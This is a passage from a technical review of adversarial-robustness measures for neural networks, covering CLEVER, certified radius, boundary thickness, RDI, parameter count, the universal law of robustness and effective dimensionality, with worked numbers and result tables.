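|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 |
| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 |

The two columns rank the networks in opposite orders. Either order could be right, since one column gives upper bounds and the other estimates lower bounds. The attack distances are also close together, and the averages cover only about 100 pictures. But these results give little reason to trust CLEVER to choose among the three networks.

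A true lower bound could never exceed a distance at which an attack succeeds. In this test, the CLEVER score exceeded such a distance for 23% of the pictures on Inception-v3, though Weng and colleagues say the excess was fairly small, and for 2% on each of the other two networks. The excess was larger on a simple CIFAR-10 network when the attack aimed at the class with the second-highest score. The average CLEVER score there was 0.599, but the attack succeeded with an average change of 0.262. The inequality above is proven, but L_j is only estimated from random points. If the steepest places fill only a tiny part of the space around a picture, those points will probably miss them, and the score will be too high.

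Ian Goodfellow objected in 2018 that gradient masking makes CLEVER overestimate the distance. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes his example and replies to it. In the example, the network first uses a staircase function to round each pixel to one of a few levels. Small changes between steps have no effect, so the gradient is zero at almost every sampled point. CLEVER divides by the size of the gradient, so it returns its maximum value, even though an attacker only has to push some pixels over the edge of a step.

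Weng and colleagues reply that CLEVER is meant for people who know how their network works and can compute the gradient as if the rounding were not there, as Athalye and colleagues did when they attacked masked networks. With this correction, neither rounding nor JPEG compression made an ImageNet network look more robust. With random target classes, its score was 0.356 without rounding, 0.262 when each colour value was cut from eight bits to three, and 0.278 when the pictures were compressed as JPEG files.

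The reply works when the tester knows which operation hides the gradient and has a good approximation for it. CLEVER was appealing partly because it was meant to be independent of any attack, but the tester now has to study each defence and adapt the calculation to it, as an attacker would. Masking that comes from training is harder to correct because there is no separate operation to replace. Weng and colleagues expect random sampling to escape small regions where the gradient is masked, but whether it does depends on how much of the surrounding space the masking affects.

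### The average certified radius

Randomized smoothing gives a lower bound with a proof. It turns a network into a new classifier that adds random Gaussian noise to a picture many times, runs the network on every noisy copy, and answers with the most common class. Let p_A be the probability of that class and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved in 2019 that no change with an ℓ2 length below the certified radius R can alter the answer:

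$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. Moving the picture by a distance r moves all its noisy copies by r/σ standard deviations. In the worst case, the top class's share falls from p_A to one half when r reaches R. With σ = 0.5, a p_A of 0.9 gives a certified radius of 0.64, and a p_A of 0.99 gives 1.16.

If p_A is one half or less, this formula certifies nothing. A version that also uses the runner-up's probability can still give a positive radius, as *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains. Either way, the guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, not the network used on its own.

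Testers estimate p_A from N noisy copies of the input and use a lower bound that has only a small probability α of being too high. The usual settings are N = 100,000 and α = 0.001. With these settings, the radius is at most about 3.8σ, even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

The average certified radius (ACR) is the mean of R over a test set, with R counted as zero for every image the smoothed classifier gets wrong. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that ACR rises with the noise level σ until σ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0, then falls because too much noise erases the region that belongs to the correct class.

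Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using the ACR. Their theorem concerns a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture. With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test set. The classifier gets those pictures right with p_A = 1, so

$$\mathrm{ACR} \ \ge\ \frac{\sigma}{K}\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\alpha^{1/N}\right)$$

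As N grows, the right-hand side grows without limit, so a useless classifier can reach any ACR. But the growth is extremely slow. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1 and the usual settings, the constant classifier would score about 0.38. It would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ noisy copies per picture to match the 0.844 of the best trained network in Sun and colleagues' experiments, so the theorem alone does not undermine comparisons between real networks.

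With two classes the problem appears at ordinary settings. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that has p_A = 0.9 on every picture and is always right, using σ = 1:

| Noisy copies (N) | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The ranking of the two classifiers changes twice as N grows. Above 200 copies, the constant classifier always scores higher, although it gets half the pictures wrong. At N = 100,000 it scores about 1.9, while the other classifier can never exceed 1.28.

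This happens because Φ⁻¹ is very steep near 1. With σ = 1, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 0.7 to a picture's radius, about as much as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another picture. Raising it from 0 to 0.49 adds nothing. A training method can therefore increase the ACR by focusing on easy pictures and neglecting hard ones.

To test whether this happens, Sun and colleagues built a training method that does it on purpose. They began with plain training on noisy pictures. Partway through, they removed the training pictures with low p_A, showed the network the easiest remaining ones more often, and searched for the noise most likely to cause mistakes on them. The results below compare their method with plain training and CAT-RS, the earlier method with the highest ACR, on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5. Certified accuracy is the share of pictures classified correctly with at least the given radius.

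| Training method | ACR | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy pictures only | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

The new method discarded 20% of the training pictures and had the highest ACR, but it had the lowest accuracy on unattacked pictures, more than nine points below plain training. At σ = 1.0 it discarded 42% and again had the highest ACR. On ImageNet, a similar method that did not repeat easy pictures achieved 85% to 97% of the best earlier improvement over plain training.

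This is strong evidence that a higher ACR need not mean more robustness across the whole test set. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the earlier progress was still real. The ACR equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius, and the newer methods certify many more pictures at large radii. Someone who needs protection against large changes might accept the loss at small ones, but the ACR doesn't show this tradeoff. Of the ten papers in Sun and colleagues' survey that customized their networks and claimed the best results, seven based that claim on the ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

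Sun and colleagues propose reporting the distribution of p_A over the test set, measured with a large N. Anyone can then convert it into certified accuracy for other settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 noisy copies and α = 0.01 requires a p_A of about 0.81, so the expected certified accuracy is the share of pictures above that value, which is 31.6% for their network. One model counts as better than another only if it has a larger share of pictures above every threshold from 0.5 to 1. Many pairs of models fail this test, and at σ = 0.5 their own network was the best at high thresholds and the worst below 0.75. Because the replacement is a curve, it has the same difficulty as the robustness curves of Risse and colleagues when two curves cross.

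### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues introduced boundary thickness in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020). It measures how gradually a network changes its answer. The tester draws a straight line from a picture x to an adversarial version x′ and follows the difference between the probabilities of the original class i and the new class j. Thickness is the length of the part of the line on which this difference lies between two chosen limits, a and b:

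$$\|x-x'\|_2 \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\left[a < p_i(x_t)-p_j(x_t) < b\right] dt, \qquad x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,x'$$

The bracket equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere, and the tester averages the result over many pictures. If the line has length 2 and the difference lies within the band along 30% of it, the thickness is 0.6. Yang and colleagues claimed that networks with thicker boundaries are more robust and have a smaller robust generalization gap.

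Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *RDI* that measures like thickness still require adversarial examples, so the result depends on the attack that supplied x′. Thickness also depends on how confident the network is. Multiplying all class scores by 1,000 changes neither robust accuracy nor the distance to the boundary, but it makes the probabilities jump from nearly 1 to nearly 0 over a very short stretch of the line, so the thickness falls almost to zero. CLEVER does not have this problem, because the multiplication increases the lead and the slope by the same factor.

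### ROBY and RDI

Two more recent measures use a network's internal features, the list of numbers that a late layer produces for each picture, instead of attacks or gradients. If pictures of the same class lie close together in this feature space and different classes lie far apart, most pictures should be far from the boundary between classes.

Jin, Chen and colleagues proposed ROBY in 2022. For each pair of classes, it calculates the average distance of each class's pictures from that class's centre, adds the two averages, and subtracts the distance between the centres. The score is the average over all pairs, and a lower score should mean a more robust network. Song and colleagues criticize ROBY for combining distances that differ in size and for rescaling them separately within each network, which puts the scores of two networks on different scales. ROBY also slows down as classes are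 added, since 200 classes form 19,900 pairs.

Their replacement, the Robustness Difference Index (RDI), sorts test pictures by the class the network assigns to them and computes two distances. IntraD is the average distance from a picture to the centre of its class, and InterD is the average distance from the class centres to the centre of all classes. Then

$$\mathrm{RDI} = \frac{\mathrm{InterD}-\mathrm{IntraD}}{\max(\mathrm{InterD},\,\mathrm{IntraD})}$$

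The result lies between −1 and 1, and higher should mean more robust. An InterD of 10 and an IntraD of 4 give 0.6.

Song and colleagues tested both scores on five image datasets and one speech dataset, with five to seven networks for each. They report no correlation coefficients, so the counts here come from their figures. RDI gave the same order as accuracy under attack for all 91 within-dataset pairs of networks, so its Kendall's τ was 1 on every dataset. ROBY gave the same order for 53 of the 91 pairs, or 58%. RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack. On the dataset with 200 classes, RDI took 8.8 seconds and ROBY took 220.

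A perfect score on so few networks calls for some caution, particularly about the attacks used to produce the reference ranking. For CIFAR-10, PGD had a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255, but took only ten steps of 0.0025. It could therefore move a pixel by at most 0.025 from its starting point, a quarter of the budget. An undefended AlexNet kept 27% accuracy under this attack, which suggests that the attack was weak and that RDI may have predicted how well networks resist weak attacks. Song and colleagues also averaged the results of four attacks instead of taking the worst case for each picture.

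On the two hardest image datasets, clean accuracy ordered 35 of 36 pairs correctly, almost as well as RDI. It did much worse on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so RDI must reflect something other than clean accuracy on those two datasets.

Another, more basic limitation of RDI is that it measures distances between features, while an attacker changes pixels. Two classes can be far apart in feature space but close in pixels if the network greatly amplifies small changes, and the formula doesn't account for that amplification. Adversarial training reduces it, and almost all the adversarially trained networks in Song and colleagues' tests had a higher RDI than their ordinary versions. But the paper does not rank adversarially trained networks against each other, so we don't know whether RDI could help someone choose between two of them.

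## Using the number of parameters

Parameter count is the easiest candidate for a robustness number to compute. It should matter in theory because a network with too few parameters cannot fit noisy data smoothly.

### The universal law of robustness

Fitting n data points generally takes about n parameters, just as solving n equations takes n unknowns. Neural networks usually have many more. *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) partly explains this by proving that fitting the points with a smooth function takes about nd parameters, where d is the number of values in each input. Smoothness here is measured by the Lipschitz constant for ℓ2 changes, taken over all inputs rather than near one picture as in CLEVER.

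Suppose a function f has p parameters and fits the training data more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law is

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

Here σ² is the variance of the label noise, and γ is how far the average squared training error falls below σ². The law needs three assumptions about the data and the network:

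- **The labels contain noise.** Without noise, a small network might represent one very smooth function that fits every point, and no lower limit on size could hold.
- **The inputs satisfy isoperimetry.** This means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on most inputs. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property, as do points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and the law also covers mixtures of such distributions.
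- **The parameters are not too large, and a small change to them changes the function only slightly.** Bubeck and Sellke show that the limit on their size is necessary once a network has three layers.

In symbols, isoperimetry requires that for every bounded function f with Lipschitz constant L and every t ≥ 0,

$$P\left(|f(x)-E[f]|\ge t\right)\ \le\ 2\,e^{-dt^2/(2cL^2)}$$

where c is a constant that depends on the data. The more dimensions the data have, the less a smooth function varies over them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without this property.

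The proof starts with a single function, chosen before anyone sees the data. Suppose the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1. To fit them, the function must output +1 on about half the inputs and −1 on the other half. But isoperimetry keeps the function's output close to its average, so at least one of these two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²). The chance that the function fits all n points is therefore at most about exp(−nd/L²).

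Training chooses among many functions, which improves the odds. With p parameters of limited size and precision, there are roughly eᵖ different functions to choose from, again ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is then at most about

$$e^{\,p-nd/L^2}$$

If L is well below √(nd/p), the exponent is a large negative number, so almost certainly no function that smooth fits the data.

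This bound is close to the best possible, because a simple construction nearly reaches it. For data spread evenly over a sphere, the function is a sum of smooth bumps, one centered at each data point with height equal to the point's label. The points are far enough apart that the bumps do not overlap. The function needs n(d + 1) parameters to store the positions and heights, and its Lipschitz constant does not depend on the number of points. With fewer parameters, one can first project the data onto about p/n dimensions, which raises the Lipschitz constant to about √(nd/p), as the law predicts.

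### Worked numbers for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training pictures with d = 3,072 values each, so nd is 153.6 million. Take one network with 36 million parameters and another with 266 million, roughly the sizes of WideResNet-28-10 and WideResNet-70-16, two designs common in adversarial training. Setting all constants to 1 gives

$$\sqrt{\frac{153.6}{36}}\approx 2.1,\qquad \sqrt{\frac{153.6}{266}}\approx 0.76$$

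The larger network has 7.4 times as many parameters, which lowers the floor on its Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 2.7.

The ratio means more than the two values, because the constants are far from 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves a version with explicit constants, in which the floor contains the factor γ/512. Since γ cannot exceed 1, the floor of 2.1 drops to 0.004 at most if c = 1, and a logarithm lowers it further. This version also requires

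$$n\gamma^2\ \ge\ 4096\,\ln(16/\delta)$$

where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, γ must be at least 0.69. If the labels are +1 and −1 and a fixed share of them is flipped at random, a network that fits them perfectly reaches this γ only if at least 22% are flipped. CIFAR-10's labels are much cleaner than that, so the explicit bound does not apply to it as it stands.

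The floor also depends on the assumption about the data. When Bubeck and Sellke replaced isoperimetry with a weaker condition, a Poincaré inequality, they could prove only a floor of about n√d/p. For the smaller network, that is 0.077, 27 times lower than under isoperimetry.

Taken literally, the law would allow even the smaller network, with a floor of 2.1 on its Lipschitz constant, to be very robust at the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The standard examples of isoperimetry scale the inputs to fill a space about 1 across. CIFAR-10 pictures with pixel values from 0 to 1 lie in a cube whose diagonal is √3,072, or about 55, so a budget of 0.5 is only about 0.009 in the theorem's units. A function with a Lipschitz constant of 2.1 can change its output by at most 0.019 within that budget, on a scale from −1 to 1.

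Real pictures fill only a small part of pixel space, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest setting d to the effective dimension of the data instead of the pixel count. This is roughly the number of directions in which the pictures vary, and is unrelated to the effective dimensionality of a network. They compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues, where robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at around 3 million. With 784 pixels and 60,000 pictures, nd is 47 million, which is clearly too high. An effective dimension between 15 and 150 gives about 1 to 10 million, much closer to the experimental results.

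Bubeck and Sellke estimate that a robust ImageNet model needs at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, while robustly trained networks in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. They raise the possibility that robust ImageNet models did not yet exist because networks were too small. The estimate depends heavily on the choice of dimension. They cite one published estimate that puts ImageNet's effective dimension at about 40. With 14 million pictures, that gives only 560 million parameters, a size that networks had already reached. Bubeck and Sellke use a higher dimension because data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions, and they call the whole comparison highly speculative. Developers can't use the prediction to decide how large a network to build, because this one uncertain input can change it by a factor of 20 to 180.

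### Why a low floor does not make a network robust

The law rules out smooth functions for networks below a certain size. Above that size, smooth functions may exist, but training may not find one. For example, two networks whose Lipschitz constants have lower bounds of 2.1 and 0.76 could have actual constants of 50 and 80, so the second network, though larger, would be less smooth. A large network can also copy a small one exactly by setting its extra parameters to zero, and it is then no more robust than the small one.

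The law differs from robust accuracy in other ways. The steepest slope may lie far from any real picture, while robust accuracy depends on how the network behaves near the test pictures. The law concerns fit to the training data, and Bubeck and Sellke describe how this relates to robustness on new data as an open problem. They prove the law only for ℓ2 changes, although they expect a similar result for ℓ∞.

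A small network can avoid the law by not fitting the noise. If training stops when the error reaches the noise level, γ is zero and the floor disappears. Bubeck and Sellke connect this to earlier experiments in which stopping adversarial training early helped. The bound still applies almost unchanged to a small network trained by distillation, in which it learns to imitate a large one, because it still has few parameters.

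### Size within and between model families

Khachaturov and Mullins measured relative robust accuracy for common trained image classifiers, including ResNets, ShuffleNets and the classification versions of YOLOv8, at ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 8/255. Larger networks usually lost a smaller share of their accuracy under attack than smaller ones in the same family, though the advantage was sometimes marginal and some families did not show it. They found little correlation between size and robustness across families.

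Both results can hold at once. Suppose family A has networks with 5, 10 and 20 million parameters and robust accuracies of 30%, 33% and 36%, while family B has networks with 25, 50 and 100 million parameters and robust accuracies of 28%, 31% and 34%. Ranking by size orders all six pairs within the families correctly, but only three of the nine pairs that mix the families, because B's networks are all larger but mostly less robust. Choosing the smaller network in a mixed pair would therefore be right more often. Kendall's τ is 1 inside each family and 0.2 over all six networks.

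The evidence within families is limited because each family had only three or four networks. A random ranking of four networks would match their order by size one time in 24. Khachaturov and Mullins examined adversarial training in a separate experiment, so their result on size may not apply to networks trained to resist attacks.

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, also found that parameter count did not correlate with robustness across a varied group of ImageNet classifiers. Luo measured robustness indirectly, by splitting each picture into eight frequency bands, from broad shapes to fine detail, and removing the bands in all 256 combinations. Luo then calculated each band's contribution to the network's predictions using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among players. A network should score high if it relies mainly on the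 broad shapes, which noise and attacks disturb less.

This evidence is weaker than evidence from a direct attack. Luo chose the band weights that correlated best with measured robustness, so that correlation is less impressive. The attacks in the comparison used budgets of 0.1 to 0.2, far above the usual 4/255, or about 0.016. Luo is also inconsistent, reporting no correlation with parameter count in the text but answering yes in a figure caption to the question of whether size plays a role. Like Khachaturov and Mullins, Luo finds that size is a poor guide to robustness across different designs, but the thesis adds little about the effect of size within one design.

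### Reward models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters

In a more recent test on language models, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, 2026) attacked reward models, which score answers to a prompt so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones. They compared three sizes of Skywork-Reward-V2, a series trained on 26 million pairs of preferred and rejected answers. As far as they know, the series had no adversarial training.

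Three of their attacks edit a rejected answer step by step until it scores higher than the preferred one, with a limit of 512 steps. The fourth inserts an unrelated sentence into the preferred answer and succeeds if the score rises. The table gives success rates, with the average number of edit steps in brackets. A lower success rate is better for the model.

| Attack | 1B | 3B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
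| Simple character and word edits | 86.0% (198) | 57.3% (347) | 84.0% (215) |
| Word-piece swaps guided by gradients | 86.3% (230) | 68.3% (308) | 88.0% (166) |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 95.0% (111) | 89.7% (180) | 93.7% (118) |
| Inserted sentence | 0.46% | 0.56% | 2.01% |

The 3B model resisted all three editing attacks best. The 1B and 8B models were about equally easy to fool with these attacks, although gradient-guided swaps needed fewer steps against the 8B model. Against inserted sentences, the smallest model did best and the largest did worst. Choosing the 8B model for robustness because of its size would therefore have been a mistake.

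Differences in ordinary accuracy do not explain the result, because Tamber and colleagues used only prompts on which every model ranked the preferred answer first before any attack. They tested the editing attacks on only 100 prompts with three rejected answers each, so the two-point gaps between the 1B and 8B models could be chance. The gap of nearly 30 points between the 1B and 3B models on simple edits is too large to be chance.

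Still, the experiment compared only three models, with one training run at each size. The 8B model started from Llama 3.1 and the two smaller ones from Llama 3.2, so they differed in more than size. The results are good evidence that robustness need not rise with size, even within a closely related series, but they do not establish that 3 billion parameters is a particularly good size.

### Width, depth and where the parameters sit

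A network can gain parameters by becoming wider (more channels per layer) or deeper (more layers). These changes can affect robustness differently even when they add the same number of parameters.

For a network with D layers, Bubeck and Sellke's floor becomes

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{Dp}}$$

The law gives little practical reason to prefer depth over width. For the same p, a larger D gives a lower floor, but this dependence on depth comes from allowing each layer to amplify its input strongly. It almost disappears if the combined amplification of all the layers stays moderate, and many training methods are designed to keep it moderate.

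Experiments suggest that the position of the parameters affects robustness. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) varied the width of the three stages in WideResNet-34-10, each of which is normally ten times the basic width. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, narrowing either of the first two stages to four times the basic width lowered robustness, but narrowing the last stage could raise it. Narrowing the last stage further, from four times to twice the basic width, lowered robustness.

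The last stage holds about three quarters of this network's 46 million parameters because its layers have the most channels. Reducing the first stage's width from ten to four lowers robustness but removes only about 2 million parameters, while reducing the last stage's width from ten to eight removes about 12 million. Parameter count treats all these parameters as interchangeable, so it may change little when robustness falls and drop sharply when robustness improves.

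*RobArch* (2023) found that the number of stages matters too. Networks with three or four stages were about equally robust, those with five were less robust, and those with six did much worse. In its best four-stage networks, each stage was deeper than the one before, except the last, which was much shallower. This fits the earlier finding that the last stage can be too large. Combining three width settings that had each worked well separately made the network less robust.

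### Training at a fixed size

Widening a network can also make the old training settings unsuitable. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, trained WideResNet-34 networks of several widths on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that minimizes

$$\text{clean loss} + \lambda\cdot(\text{penalty for predictions that change under attack})$$

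The setting λ controls how much weight training gives to stability. Wu and colleagues call a picture stable if no allowed change alters the network's answer, whether or not that answer is correct. A picture counts towards robust accuracy only if it is stable and the network's answer is correct.

With the same λ, wider networks were more accurate on clean pictures but stable on fewer of them. A network five times the basic width had slightly higher robust accuracy than one ten times the basic width. Suppose, for example, that widening a network makes it right on five more pictures out of 100, three of which are stable, but makes its answer unstable on six pictures it previously got right under attack. Clean accuracy then rises by five points while robust accuracy falls by three.

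Researchers had often tuned λ on a small network and reused it for a large one, which put the large network at a disadvantage. Wu and colleagues recommend a larger λ for wider networks and report that this improves their robustness. Mądry and colleagues had earlier found that a much wider network gained in both clean and robust accuracy, so the effect of width can depend on the training method as well as the size.

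This complicates any test that holds the training recipe fixed, because such a test measures the effect of enlarging a network and changing nothing else. The universal law concerns what a network of a given size could achieve under the best training, and testing that would require tuning the recipe separately for each size. A large network can be less robust than a small one under a fixed recipe but more robust when the recipe is tuned for each.

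Training can also change robustness greatly without changing the number of parameters. Tamber and colleagues trained their own 3B reward models from one starting model, with and without a combination of four kinds of adversarial training. The combination lowered the success rate of simple edits from 93.3% to 62.7%, of gradient-guided swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, and of inserted sentences from 2.33% to 0.03%. Average accuracy on ordinary preference tests fell only from 63.3% to 62.9%. The improvement on simple edits was about as large as the gap between the 1B and 3B Skywork models.

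Training data may matter as much. The 3B Skywork model started from the same model as Tamber and colleagues' own but was trained on far more preference data. Simple edits succeeded against it 57.3% of the time, compared with 93.3% for their model without adversarial training. Other details of training probably differed, so data may not explain the whole gap. The two models are the same size, so parameter count cannot reflect this difference in robustness.

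### When parameter count is a useful first guess

Parameter count is most useful for planning, before there is a trained network to attack. If a developer intends to use one design, one dataset and one training method, a reasonable first guess is that a larger version will be more robust. The guess is better when the sizes differ by a large factor and the developer can retune settings such as λ. The count is of little or no use for choosing between a ResNet and a YOLOv8, or between two networks of the same design with different training.

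The parameter count can also show that a network is too small. In Mądry and colleagues' MNIST experiments, networks with fewer than about 200,000 parameters did no better under attack than random guessing, while larger ones did far better. This threshold depends on the data and the network's design, so a developer has to find it by training networks of a few sizes. To predict how much robustness additional parameters will add, the developer has to fit a curve to measured results, because the universal law gives only a lower bound.

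## Computing effective dimensionality from the curvature of the loss

Effective dimensionality (N_eff) is a soft count of the directions in which the loss curves. It depends on the trained parameters and on data, so unlike parameter count, it can differ between networks of the same design and size. Khachaturov and Mullins propose it as a measure of robustness, with lower values indicating more robust networks.

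### From MacKay's question to a formula

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, trace the idea of effective dimensionality to Cleveland's 1979 work on fitting smooth curves to data. David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992 to measure how many of a network's parameters the data had determined. At about the same time, Moody suggested that this number could serve as a proxy for a network's error on new data.

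MacKay's question comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes what we know about a parameter as a probability distribution. This distribution is called the prior before we see any data and the posterior afterwards. Suppose the prior for one parameter has a variance of 1 and the data give the loss a curvature of 9 along that parameter. In a linear model with Gaussian noise, the posterior variance is 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1, so the data have removed 90% of the uncertainty. With a curvature of only 0.1, they would have removed 9%.

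In general, the data remove a share λ/(λ + z), where λ is the curvature and z is 1 divided by the prior variance. Effective dimensionality adds up these shares:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+z}$$

For a network with k parameters, the λᵢ are the k eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along one direction in parameter space. A direction with λ far above z adds almost 1 to the sum, and one with λ far below z adds almost nothing. If the eigenvalues are 100, 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 and z = 1, the terms are 0.99, 0.91, 0.50, 0.09 and 0.01, so N_eff is 2.5.

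Maddox and colleagues prove that in a linear model with more parameters than data points, the data can determine at most one direction in parameter space per data point. A linear model with a million parameters and 1,000 data points therefore has an N_eff of at most 1,000. They expected large networks to behave similarly, with many directions in which the parameters can change with little effect.

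They checked this on a network with 2,181 parameters that classifies points on a plane. Moving the parameters a distance of about 10 along the 500 least curved directions left every point's label unchanged, while moving them by 0.1 along the three most curved directions substantially shifted the boundary between the classes. On a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 parameters, moves that avoided the 200 most curved directions left more than 99% of the labels unchanged for both training and test images.

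### Choosing z

In the Bayesian interpretation, z describes how strongly we believed before training that the parameters are small. In practice, the tester chooses z, and the choice affects N_eff. With the five eigenvalues above, N_eff is 3.5 when z = 0.1 and 1.5 when z = 10.

The choice of z can also reverse the ranking of two networks by N_eff. Suppose network A has two eigenvalues of 100, network B has five eigenvalues of 1, and all their other eigenvalues are zero. Network A has the lower N_eff at z = 1 (1.98 against 2.5), but network B has the lower N_eff at z = 10 (0.45 against 1.82).

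The scale of the loss matters for the same reason. Some programs average the loss over the pictures and others sum it. On a test set of 10,000 pictures, summing makes every eigenvalue 10,000 times larger. With z = 1, a direction whose curvature is 0.001 under the averaged loss contributes 0.001 to N_eff, but the same direction contributes 0.91 under the summed loss. Values of N_eff are comparable only if they were computed with the same z and the same loss scale.

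### Estimating the eigenvalues

A network with 11 million parameters has a Hessian with about 120 trillion entries, too many to store. Maddox and colleagues use the Lanczos method, which needs only the product of the Hessian and a chosen direction. This product describes how the gradient changes when the parameters move slightly in that direction, so it can be computed without writing out the Hessian. Starting from a random direction, the method repeats this multiplication and builds a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the Hessian's largest ones. Maddox and colleagues ran 100 steps to get about 100 eigenvalues.

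This estimate leaves out almost all the eigenvalues, so it is too low. With 100 eigenvalues, it cannot exceed 100. Maddox and colleagues argue that the missing eigenvalues are close to zero and contribute negligibly, but whether they do depends on z. If 11 million missing eigenvalues averaged 0.00001 and z were 1, they would add about 110, more than the whole estimate. The results for networks of up to 6,000 parameters, for which they computed every eigenvalue, are somewhat reassuring. As these networks became deeper, their test loss rose and then fell, and so did N_eff.

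The formula also assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, which holds at a minimum of the loss. Training usually stops near a minimum but not exactly at one, so some eigenvalues can be negative. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that positive and negative eigenvalues can cancel in the Hessian's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues. Negative eigenvalues can distort N_eff more than the trace, because a term grows without bound as its eigenvalue approaches −z. With z = 1, an eigenvalue of −0.5 contributes −1, one of −0.99 contributes −99, and one of −1.5 contributes 3.

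### Tracking test loss where parameter count failed

Maddox and colleagues wanted to explain double descent, in which test loss falls, rises and then falls again as networks get larger. Parameter count only rises, so it can't be used to identify which networks have low test loss. They trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths on CIFAR-100 and calculated N_eff from the training data alone. Once the networks were wide enough to fit the training data almost perfectly, N_eff fell along with the test loss as width increased.

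Their explanation is that the parameters of a network barely large enough to fit the data must have very precise values, so the loss curves steeply in many directions. In larger networks, flat regions with low loss take up much more of the parameter space, and training finds them more easily.

A second experiment varied the width and depth of convolutional networks. Networks with the same number of parameters had quite different test losses. The wide, shallow networks fitted the training data but did badly on new data, and had a high N_eff. Deeper networks had a lower N_eff and a lower test loss.

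The table gives Pearson correlations with test loss. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line. The table covers only networks with a training loss below 0.1 and includes path norm and its logarithm for comparison.

| Networks trained on CIFAR-100 | N_eff | Path norm | Log of path norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, varying width | 0.94 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| The same, with 20% of labels corrupted | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
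| Convolutional networks, varying width and depth | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

N_eff did much better than path norm, but the logarithm of path norm did as well as N_eff or better. Maddox and colleagues found this transformation after a long search for a version of path norm that worked, and they say it is sensitive to which network sizes are compared. They prefer N_eff because it also offers a reason why a network should do well on new data.

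They set two conditions for using it. The networks must have the same parameterization, meaning that the same kind of parameters produce the output in the same way, and they must all have a low training loss. The low training loss is needed because a network too small to fit the data can have a very low N_eff and still perform badly.

### Ordinary networks under attack

Khachaturov and Mullins moved the measure from ordinary test loss to adversarial robustness. They had first tried another complexity measure, generalized degrees of freedom, but found it too expensive to compute, and it did not converge for larger models. They then calculated N_eff for about 50 ordinary trained networks:

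| Dataset | Families, with three or four sizes each |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | ResNet, ShuffleNetV2, YOLOv8 classifiers |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | ResNet, MobileNetV2, RepVGG, ShuffleNetV2, VGG |

They attacked each network with PGD and AutoAttack at eight ℓ∞ budgets, from 1/255 to 8/255. As a comparison without an adversary, they also added Gaussian noise at eight strengths, with standard deviations from 0.05 to 0.4. They plotted relative accuracy under each disturbance against N_eff.

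Networks with a lower N_eff generally kept more of their accuracy. The pattern was clearest for random noise, where it appeared on all three datasets. Under AutoAttack the correlation was also generally negative, especially on ImageNet and CIFAR-100, but ResNet on ImageNet and VGG on the two CIFAR datasets were exceptions. Under PGD, some networks, again including VGG, did better at higher N_eff.

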